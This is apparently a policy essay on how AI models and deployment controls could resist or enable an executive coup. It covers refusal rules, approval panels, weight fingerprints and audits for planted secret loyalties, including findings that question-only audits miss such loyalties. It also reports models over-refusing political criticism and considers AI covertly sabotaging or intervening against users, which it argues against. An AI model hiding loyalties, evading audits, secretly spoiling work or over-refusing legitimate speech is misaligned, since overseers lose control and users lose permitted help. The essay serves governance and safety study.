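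Other researchers have tested models' political leanings. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, treat a lean towards democracy or authoritarianism as a distinct political bias. The team's earlier summary, *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs* (2025), reports that when models were asked for role models, up to half of the political figures they named were authoritarian. This is weak evidence on Hall's question, because a model that names authoritarian figures may still refuse to draw up an arrest list. The team also found stronger authoritarian leanings when it asked in Mandarin, which is a reason to test refusals in the language a government will use.

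### How far training carries over

No developer can train a model on every order a future president might give, so the model has to apply what it learned to new cases. The evidence on how well models do this is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits.

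A developer who trained a model to refuse a thousand examples of coup plots might get an excellent score on the Dictatorship Eval but much less protection in a real ministry. Teaching the model why officials should not help a leader escape the law seems more promising. However, the experiments did not test that, and fictional dilemmas are very different from real tasks such as working with a voter database.

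Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

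These findings cast more doubt on a model's ability to recognise illegitimate power than on its ability to follow clear laws. A model can look up a statute that forbids removing voters from the rolls within 90 days of an election, but it has to apply a general idea of legitimacy to circumstances its developers did not foresee. A ruler who trains a model to obey him could face the same problem, since its obedience may not carry over to the emergency in which he needs it.

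### Declining and acting against the user

The refusals discussed so far leave the user free to do the job some other way. A model could go further and warn a journalist, lock the president's account or deliberately spoil the arrest list while appearing to help. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids its models to adopt goals such as "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. OpenAI monitors how people use its models and may refer some serious threats to the police, but its staff, not the model, review the case and make that decision.

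The current version keeps a similar approach, which Mowshowitz summarises as letting the AI warn people that they are making a mistake but not substitute its own judgement for theirs.

This limit makes sense even when the user is a would-be dictator. Suppose a government sends a model a million requests a day, and the model mistakes ten of them, or one in 100,000, for part of a coup. The innocent officials who sent them will have to explain themselves or do the work by hand if the model declines, but they will face a lockout or a public accusation if it locks accounts or calls the press.

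Intervention would also give plotters a new way to seize power. A colonel who could convince the palace system that the president was breaking the law might get it to lock the president out, and would then no longer need to defeat the guard. A model that only refuses orders is less vulnerable to this trick, but a forged court ruling could still lead the guard's system to stop taking the president's orders. That refusal could be enough for a coup to succeed, much as Paine's soldiers can bring down a ruler by staying in barracks. Systems that defend a building therefore need a more reliable way to check legal claims than systems that write letters.

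A refusal should also be open. If a model quietly did poor work instead, the official could not tell a refusal from a fault, appeal against the refusal or correct a mistake. A bad ruler learns from an open refusal that he needs another tool, but the refusal also leaves evidence that he asked.

### A disputed emergency order

Suppose bombs go off in a capital ten days before an election. The president declares an emergency, which the constitution allows for 30 days if the legislature approves it within 72 hours. The legislature has not met. A judge has suspended the decree, but the attorney general argues that the judge had no power to do so. The interior ministry orders its AI system to route ambulances around closed streets, list 400 people for detention, including 30 opposition candidates, and erase the record of how it chose the 400.

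The model cannot settle the legal dispute, but it can compare the expected harm of carrying out the order with that of refusing. Let *p* be the chance that the decree is valid, *R* the harm from refusing a valid order, and *C* the harm from carrying out an invalid one. The expected harm is *pR* for refusing and (1 − *p*)*C* for carrying out the order, so carrying it out does less expected harm when *p* is above *C*/(*R* + *C*).

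People could die if the model refuses to route the ambulances, while routing them under an invalid decree does almost no harm. If *R* is 50 and *C* is 1, the model should help whenever the chance that the decree is valid is above about 2%. If the model declines to write the detention list, staff can review the cases by hand, but detaining candidates unlawfully could decide the election. If *R* is 1 and *C* is 20, the model should help only if the chance is above about 95%. If the model estimates a 60% chance that the decree is valid, it should route the ambulances and decline to write the list.

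The order to erase the record is an easier case, because the ministry loses very little if it has to wait for a final ruling. The model should decline, say so openly, and offer to help find the people who planted the bombs. It should not warn the candidates or alter the ministry's files. If the ministry has specific evidence against one candidate, an officer can take it to a judge.

Doing nothing can be risky. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells a model to default to inaction when two of its highest rules conflict. Suppose the electoral commission has told its AI system to send the ballots to the printer, and the president, who wants to postpone the election, orders the system to stop. If the system does nothing, the president gets the delay he wants. The system should keep following the commission's instructions until a court rules otherwise. This would not be acting against its user, because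 the president is not its user.

A final ruling that the decree is valid would remove much of the doubt about the detentions, although the candidates would keep whatever rights the constitution protects in an emergency. If the president dismissed the judge before she could rule, his purpose would be easier to see, even though the legal position might become more uncertain. A model that also refused to help with illegitimate power would then have reason to keep declining, even after a new judge approved the decree.

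### Does refusal give a company a veto?

Two contract terms led Hegseth to accuse Anthropic of seeking a veto over military decisions. A refusal trained into the model could be a stronger veto, since it might still work when the company had no access to the system. The objection, which Hall states fairly, is that people already have an elected government and a legal system to govern them, and private companies should not take their place by deciding which government requests are acceptable.

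Developers have a great deal of power here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while everyone else directs the models within those boundaries. OpenAI shares some of the worry about this power. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to follow by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

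Law-following answers this objection best, because legislators write the laws and courts interpret them. O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law itself to require this behaviour. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a government should verify that agents will obey the law before it entrusts them with power. A refusal required by the legislature would be a public check like any other. The answer is incomplete, though, because the company would still influence how the model interprets unclear laws.

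A rule against illegitimate power is harder to defend in this way, since the developer decides what "illegitimate" covers. It would help if the developer published the rule with examples and limited it to serious cases, such as cancelling an election or defying a court's final judgment. An elected government could then see what the model would decline to do before signing a contract, and choose another supplier if it disagreed.

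That choice also weakens the claim that a refusal is a veto. While officials can still do the work by hand, a refusal inconveniences the government but doesn't stop it from acting. A refusal can stop the government if a ministry has dismissed the officials who knew how to do the work, or if every available model has the same rule, so the objection will become stronger as governments automate more. It would then be safer to keep some trained people in the most important offices than to rely on either the president or the developer always being right.

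Companies may not apply their rules to every model either. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic published the constitution for Claude's "mainline, general-purpose models". A government that buys a specialised model should ask which rules the developer trained it to follow.

### When the ruler rewrites the law

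A model that follows the law can become a tool of whoever writes the law. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material critical of governments and leaders. It reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that they refused 34% of requests about restrictive countries and 14% of requests about permissive ones. *An Export We Don't Want* says the Board picked the five restrictive countries because they enforced laws that make criticising the authorities a crime.

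The Board sent its requests from Australia to models hosted mainly in the United States, so those laws hardly applied to the person asking. The test does not show why the models refused more often, and deference to foreign law is only one possible explanation, but the pattern helps rulers who punish criticism whatever its cause.

OpenAI's 2025 rule on local law is meant to limit this problem. Under it, the model should follow the law where it operates, subject to the company's red lines, and tell the user whenever legal requirements make it leave something out. A citizen would then at least know that the answer was incomplete.

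A developer could instead train the model to ignore constitutional changes that a ruler makes to entrench himself. The developer would then have to decide which amendments fit that description, and so would again hold a private veto over them. A model that held to the old constitution might also obstruct a legitimate reform that voters approved in a referendum.

An AI that follows the law protects best against an executive coup at the start, when the leader still has to break rules that courts and legislators have not yet changed for him. Once he controls the courts and legislature, the same behaviour may help him enforce his new laws. *Law-Following AI* bases part of its argument on the legitimacy of democratically made laws, and that part does not apply to a ruler's decrees.

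### When the ruler replaces the model

If a model refuses him, a ruler can also retrain it, provided he has a copy of the weights, or buy another. He already had a wide choice in March 2026, since DeepSeek complied with most of Hall's open requests. He may even find a model that refuses requests from the public but obeys him. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found that models developed in China refused substantially more often than models from elsewhere, and they link the difference to government censorship. They tested political questions, so their finding is compatible with DeepSeek helping with repression.

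But replacing a model takes time and people. The new one may be less capable, and staff have to connect it to the ministry's databases and check that it works. A refusal that causes a week's delay does little to stop a ruler who has been preparing for two years, but the final confrontations that Bou Nassif describes sometimes lasted only a few days. A leader who discovers the refusal on the night he sends the order may have no time to replace the system.

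A careful ruler would test the model with a harmless version of the order months before giving the real one. If it refused, he would have to ask the supplier for permission to retrain it, hire technicians who could do so secretly, or change suppliers. Each option would give someone outside his circle a chance to notice what he wants. How much a refusal protects against him therefore depends on how hard it is for him to get the weights and on who has to approve changes to the model.

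## Which deployment controls would blunt these demands

A legislature can require a president to get other people's approval before changing a model or giving it certain orders, regardless of which orders the model would refuse. Retraining the model doesn't remove these controls, because they aren't part of it. But somebody can usually repeal them, dismiss the people who apply them or stop funding them, and most of them slow a government down. Assessing a control therefore means asking which demand it blunts, who can remove it, and how much speed or effectiveness the government loses by using it.

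Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists eight rules in a table, which it calls preliminary. One, on using AI's hacking skills to secure critical systems first, is mainly a defence against intruders. The other seven apply more directly to what a ruler would ask for.

By late 2026 the United States, which has an unusually detailed public record, had put very few of these controls into law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later list of proposals, notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. Nothing specifically regulates general-purpose AI in the military.

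The annual US defence bill could require some of these controls. Under a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June, human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In mid-October the bill existed in two versions, one from the full House and one from the Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails.

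| Forethought's rule | Position in the United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law | Developers' own rules cover part of this, and law-following AI in government is still a proposal |
| No one person controls enough military AI for a coup | Still a proposal |
| AI refuses to help insert secret loyalties | Left largely to developers |
| Military AI comes from several developers | The Pentagon has several suppliers |
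| Government bodies oversee AI weapons development | The Senate draft would turn the directive's review process into law |
| Many people share general and strategic capabilities | Companies sell most models widely, but parts of the government get some of them early |
| Government AI serves no party's interests | An executive order requires ideologically neutral models, which doesn't settle what officials use them for |

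### Who may command the machines

In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. Divided command is an attempt to keep such refusals possible when machines replace troops.

Forethought suggests two designs. In the first, each small group of autonomous weapons would answer to a different junior officer, so a general who wanted to use many of them would need the cooperation of officers who might refuse. In the second, a large group could act together, but only after several people had approved its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful ones.

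Dividing the machines among officers blunts the demand for forces that a handful of people can run from one building. How well it works depends on how many machines a plot needs. Suppose 20 officers each command 100 armed drones, and a plotter needs any 1,000 of the 2,000. If each officer independently has a 30% chance of obeying an unlawful order, the plotter has about a 5% chance of getting enough drones. If each has a 70% chance of obeying, the plotter's chance rises to about 98%. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a limit on how many machines each officer commands may look strict and still be too high.

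The Senate draft would also create a single command for robotics and autonomous systems, with duties that include joint training, doctrine and "operational employment". The military has good reasons to want this, since machines from different services need to work together. The command would add little risk if it mainly trained and equipped forces that fought under existing commanders, but it would concentrate control if its own commander could send all the machines into action.

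A ruler who fears his officers should like divided command, because he already divides command of his army in much the same way. It protects him from his generals but leaves him with sole authority over all of them. To restrain him too, the law has to stop him from commanding the machines directly and from dismissing officers at will until he finds some who obey.

Forethought also considers, more tentatively, banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Soldiers alone would deal with a human insurrection, while the machines could still fight foreign invaders. Of all these rules, this one most directly blunts the demand for machines that replace soldiers who will not fire. The ban would put soldiers at more risk, because they would have to face armed rebels without the machines. A court would also have to decide who counts as an invader, since a ruler might describe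 protesters as foreign agents.

Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that people control and that works even if the model doesn't behave as its developers intended. This would help against a secretly loyal system or a malfunctioning one. But a president who held all the switches could turn off the army's machines and leave his own guard's running, so different institutions should hold the switches for different forces.

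### Who must approve an order

Suppose a law says that three of five office-holders must approve any order to use armed machines inside the country. If each independently backs an unlawful order with probability 30%, the order passes about 16% of the time, compared with 30% if a single office-holder decided. If the ruler appoints five loyalists who each independently back the order with probability 90%, it passes about 99% of the time.

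He doesn't need to replace all five.

| Loyalists among the five | Chance that an unlawful order passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5 | 99% |

With one loyalist on it, the panel is slightly worse than a single independent approver. Adding approvers helps much less than protecting their independence. If the law required four of seven independent approvers, an unlawful order would still pass about 13% of the time, three percentage points less often than if it required three of five. A legislator drafting such a rule should therefore focus mostly on who appoints the approvers, how long they serve and who can dismiss them. The legislature might choose two, the highest court two and the president one, all for fixed terms that end in different years.

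The calculation also assumes that the approvers decide independently. If all five follow the attorney general's legal opinion, they are in effect one approver, and the chance goes back to 30%. Giving each of them a separate legal adviser would help.

The main drawback is delay. Suppose officials can reach each approver within ten minutes 80% of the time. They will reach at least three of the five about 94% of the time, but all five only 33% of the time, so a rule requiring unanimity would usually fail to authorize an emergency order in time. Even getting three approvals takes too long when a missile has to be shot down. Officers on duty could operate such defences without approval, and the rule could apply to orders that send armed machines into the country's own cities, where an hour's delay usually does less harm.

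A president can remove the panel alone if he created it by decree. If a statute created it, he needs the legislature's help or has to wait for vacancies. He could also protect himself by exempting orders from his office, so that the panel restrains only his generals. More subtly, he could fill the panel with loyalists and use their five signatures to make an unlawful order look respectable.

### Who may change the model

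Controlling the orders given to an AI system is of little use if one technician can retrain it overnight. Forethought recommends that different teams handle different stages of development, that several people review the code, and that someone take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the weights. An auditor with a copy of the fingerprint can later check whether the ministry is still running the model that passed its tests.

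A fingerprint shows that somebody changed the model, but not what the change does. Governments retrain models for good reasons, such as adding a local language, so the rule should require a second office to approve each change and repeat the tests. This blunts the ruler's demand for a private copy from which he can remove the refusals. The review might add days to an update, which seems tolerable for a system that processes warrants. For a system under cyberattack, one office could install an urgent repair and the other could review it the next morning.

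Governments also need protection from suppliers' changes. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a company's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what an army is able to decide in practice. It cites purchasing guidance that calls for version control, tests before each new version and the right to restore an old one. These requests are reasonable, but a ruler could use that right to bring back an older model that refused less, so restoring a version should require the same approval as any other change.

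Within the developer, the most senior people need the closest watching. Forethought calls for security that holds even against a company's executives, since they might demand the permissions needed to insert a secret loyalty. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that companies grant access to their strongest internal systems in tiers according to need, and set up a board and a separate team to oversee how staff use them. A ruler has good reason to want these controls at the company that supplies his AI while avoiding them in his own government, so a government that demands them from a company should accept the same ones for its own copy of the system.

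Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that access reviewers have to consider all permissions together, because permissions that pass review separately may be unsafe in combination.

### Who supplies it

Under Forethought's rule about several providers, a government should buy military machines from more than one manufacturer, and those manufacturers should rely on more than one AI developer. Otherwise, a single developer could still compromise all the machines. Relying on several developers is harder because the AI market is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through developers' APIs.

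Using several independent suppliers protects a country against hidden control by one company, and against losing every system when one company fails. It does little to stop a president who wants obedience, because he can switch to another supplier, and the one with the fewest conditions has an advantage in competing for the government's business. OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms that Anthropic refused, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

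Changing suppliers takes time, however. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) says that Claude went on processing targets despite Trump's order because classified systems relied on it too heavily for anyone to simply remove it. That dependence could give a supplier leverage in a later negotiation, but here it meant that the military kept using a model whose maker it had just punished. Keeping a second system ready would have avoided the problem, but it would have required connecting and testing everything twice.

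Suppliers are independent only if the government can't ruin or reward them at will. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reports that a Senate panel wants to limit the Pentagon's direct investments in companies and require an oversight board and briefings. Such investments can keep a small but useful manufacturer in business, but they can also make its owners depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the stake, much as Syria's import licences did. Publishing the stakes and the reasons for them would cost little.

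### What contracts can do

Forethought thinks contracts between AI companies and governments are a particularly promising control because they are fairly easy to introduce and can give each side a veto over dangerous uses. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) also favours vetoes. It argues from nuclear non-proliferation, bioethics and labour rights that limiting a particular use requires the authority to stop it, not just the ability to see it.

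Anthropic's contract gave the company neither. The government version of Claude has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Forethought adds that government contracts often require companies to keep no data. A company in this position would probably learn of a breach from news reports.

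An army has good reasons to keep its prompts from a contractor, so a contract could send the scores to an inspector with the right security clearance who works for neither the company nor the ministry. The inspector would need to look only at the highest-scoring cases. This would blunt the demand for systems whose records only the ruler can read, and it would hardly slow the work.

Contract terms also protect only as long as the supplier is willing to lose the customer. Other companies will have noticed that Anthropic lost more than one contract, and that the federal appeals court found "ample support" for its exclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The same terms would be much stronger if a statute required them in every government AI contract, because no rival could then win business by leaving them out and nobody could call them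 a company's veto.

Rulers can write contract terms for their own protection too. A clause that forbids the supplier from cutting off service protects a president in the middle of an executive coup as much as it protects troops in the middle of an operation. A narrower clause would guarantee service for a fixed period unless a court ordered the supplier to stop. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one, and the same clause could require such help.

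### Who inspects it

Forethought says auditors checking for secret loyalties should have access to the model's internals, its training data, and ideally the code that produced both, along with its change history. Outside auditors have fewer conflicts of interest, but if a company refuses to give them full access, Forethought would accept an internal team with deep access and an external team with less.

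What an audit can detect depends heavily on what the auditors can access. In experiments reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), audits that only questioned a model mostly missed loyalties that the researchers had planted, while checks of the training data did better. *AI Integrity* describes four complementary defences: securing the computers used in development, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring it in use. It describes all four as significantly underdeveloped and market funding for the missing research as doubtful. It therefore recommends that the US government fund that research, publish voluntary security standards and test the developers' defences.

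A clean audit is therefore weak reassurance for now. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 2% chance that a model has a secret loyalty. If an audit that would catch 30% of such loyalties finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 1.4%. If the audit would catch 80% of them, the chance falls to about 0.4%. An official who receives an audit report should first ask what the auditors were able to see.

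Audits for secret loyalties mainly limit a supplier's covert control, so a ruler will often welcome them. They may do nothing about a model that openly puts him above the law, because they look for hidden loyalties and this one would be in the model's written instructions. A ruler could also have the supplier's version audited and then retrain it. Auditors should therefore inspect the version that the ministry actually runs, which they can confirm from its fingerprint, and test whether it follows unlawful orders from the ruler.

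A thorough audit may take weeks, and it gives more people access to secrets that foreign spies would want. A government can end the audit by withdrawing the auditors' security clearances, unless a court or the legislature grants them.

A government can also weaken an inspector by cutting its budget, without changing any law, so a guaranteed budget protects an auditor better than a long list of powers. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that AI systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association notes.

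### Who else gets the strongest models

A president or general with sole access to the best AI for planning and law could find weaknesses in the constitution that nobody else has noticed. Forethought proposes sharing such capabilities, with different limits for different kinds. Strategic and general-purpose skills should go to the public where possible. Cyber skills should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Few people should have the tools for designing weapons, and several government bodies should oversee how they use them.

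Where the public can't have a capability, Forethought wants trusted outsiders to get the same access as the head of state. These outsiders would include auditors, legislators from several parties, journalists and the developer's staff. An opposition legislator could then ask the model how a proposed emergency law might be abused, and get as good an answer as the president's lawyers did.

Recent steps have moved both toward and away from equal access to AI across the branches of the US government. In August 2025 Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced an agreement to provide the government version of Claude to the executive, Congress and the courts. According to Forethought, a later executive order gives at least some parts of the government up to 30 days with new frontier models before other trusted partners receive them. A month could be useful for repairing weaknesses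 in government computers, but it could also be long enough to matter in a political crisis. The gap would be easy to close by giving cleared staff in Congress and the courts the same models on the same day.

Sharing access to AI planning tools blunts a ruler's demand to be the only one who can grant it. Sharing also lets more people steal or misuse the tools, which is a strong reason to restrict those used for dangerous weapons research but a weak reason to restrict those used for legal analysis. A ruler who is afraid of his officers will claim the risk is just as serious for both. He may also agree to share access but choose the recipients himself, so each party in the legislature should choose its own recipients.

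### Who is told

Most of these controls depend on somebody outside the ministry learning what happened. Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI comprehensively, that the law treat these logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious cases to a special court or a congressional committee. It also wants intelligence and military staff to be free to report abuses to Congress, and Congress's audit office to have more capacity to examine AI in national security.

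AI could make this kind of oversight easier because AI systems produce written records that other software can search, whereas two officials can agree on something in a corridor without leaving a record. But the person responsible for searching the logs has to have an interest in finding a problem. A legislature controlled by the president's party may never ask for the logs. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which gives the next Congress more reason to ask for them.

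The Senate draft would do more about machines that replace soldiers than about software that ranks officials by loyalty. It would require records of how weapons select targets and a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

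Complete logs would also show a ruler who can read them which clerk asked the model whether an order was legal and which one took three days to carry it out. To keep oversight from becoming surveillance of the people it is meant to protect, a court could hold the logs under seal and open them only for a stated reason. The president's office should have to apply to the court for access, as anyone else would.

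Reports that arrive a month late are more useful against an executive coup than against a coup that lasts two days, which they cannot stop. An executive coup usually needs preparation, such as a new ranking of election staff, a change to the model's instructions, or a request to delete old records. Each would leave an entry that a committee could question while the courts were still independent. The reports carry some risk of leaks, which a small committee with members from every large party can reduce.

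### If the ruler can remove them anyway

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these controls on his way to taking power. But it argues that he cannot remove some of them alone, such as legislative oversight or contract limits that the supplier enforces technically. Others become harder to remove once they work smoothly and people understand the reasons for them. And some leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity.

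A control can be worth having even when it is far from reliable, because it may deter a coup that it would probably fail to stop. Suppose a president values a successful executive coup at 50, a failed one at −100, and a comfortable retirement at zero. He will try only if he thinks his chance of success is above about 67%. Controls that lowered it from 75% to 60% would deter him, even though the coup would probably still succeed if he tried.

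This reply is weaker if the president expects prosecution after he leaves office. If he values that outcome at −80 in the same arithmetic, he has much less to lose by trying. He will try whenever his chance of success is above about 13%, so cutting it from 75% to 60% does not change his decision. Controls that only make an attempt harder therefore deter an opportunist much better than a leader who is afraid of prison. Protection against a frightened leader depends on whether enough independent people can stop the order.

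Removing a control also takes time and is often visible. If a president has to dismiss two approvers, revoke an auditor's clearance and ask the legislature to repeal a reporting rule, judges, officers and voters get several warnings before he gives the unlawful order. Suppliers and officials can decide in advance which of these steps will make them stop cooperating. Otherwise, each step may look too small to act on.

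Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to support these limits if they consider them without knowing who will hold power next. Few politicians think that way for long, but a party that may lose the next election has a practical reason to limit what the winner can do with the military's AI systems. Congress has to pass a defence bill every year, which gives such a party a regular chance to write these limits into law.
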